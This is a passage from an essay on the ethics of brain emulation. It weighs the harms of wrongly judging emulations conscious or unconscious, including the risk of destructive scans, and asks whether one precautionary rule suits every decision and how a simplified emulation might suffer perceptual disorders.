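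Wrongly judging an emulation to be conscious can also do harm. Researchers might give up experiments that would have helped patients, or keep using live animals when an unconscious program would have worked as well. If emulations had legal protection, their owners might have to keep millions of unconscious programs running with resources that people or animals needed.

In the worst case, a person agrees to a destructive scan because they believe they will wake up as an emulation. If the simplified emulation is unconscious, the person has died, though a program with their memories may still report that the procedure worked. Someone already close to death might reasonably accept this risk, but a healthy person could lose decades of life.

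Applying a single rule such as "when in doubt, treat it as conscious" to every decision is therefore a bad idea. In a laboratory, the rule protects an emulation that might suffer. But it would reassure someone deciding whether to be scanned that the emulation will be conscious, even though that is uncertain. The same uncertain evidence can justify both sparing an emulation pain and advising a healthy person not to be replaced by one.

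Even if we concluded that the emulation was conscious, we would still have to decide how to treat it. The additive version might see lines that are not there, or keep seeing an image after it has gone. If it is conscious, an engineer who chose this version to save memory may have given it a lasting visual disorder. Before running it for long, the engineer should ask it what it sees and compare its answers with the original person's, although its answers cannot prove that it sees anything.
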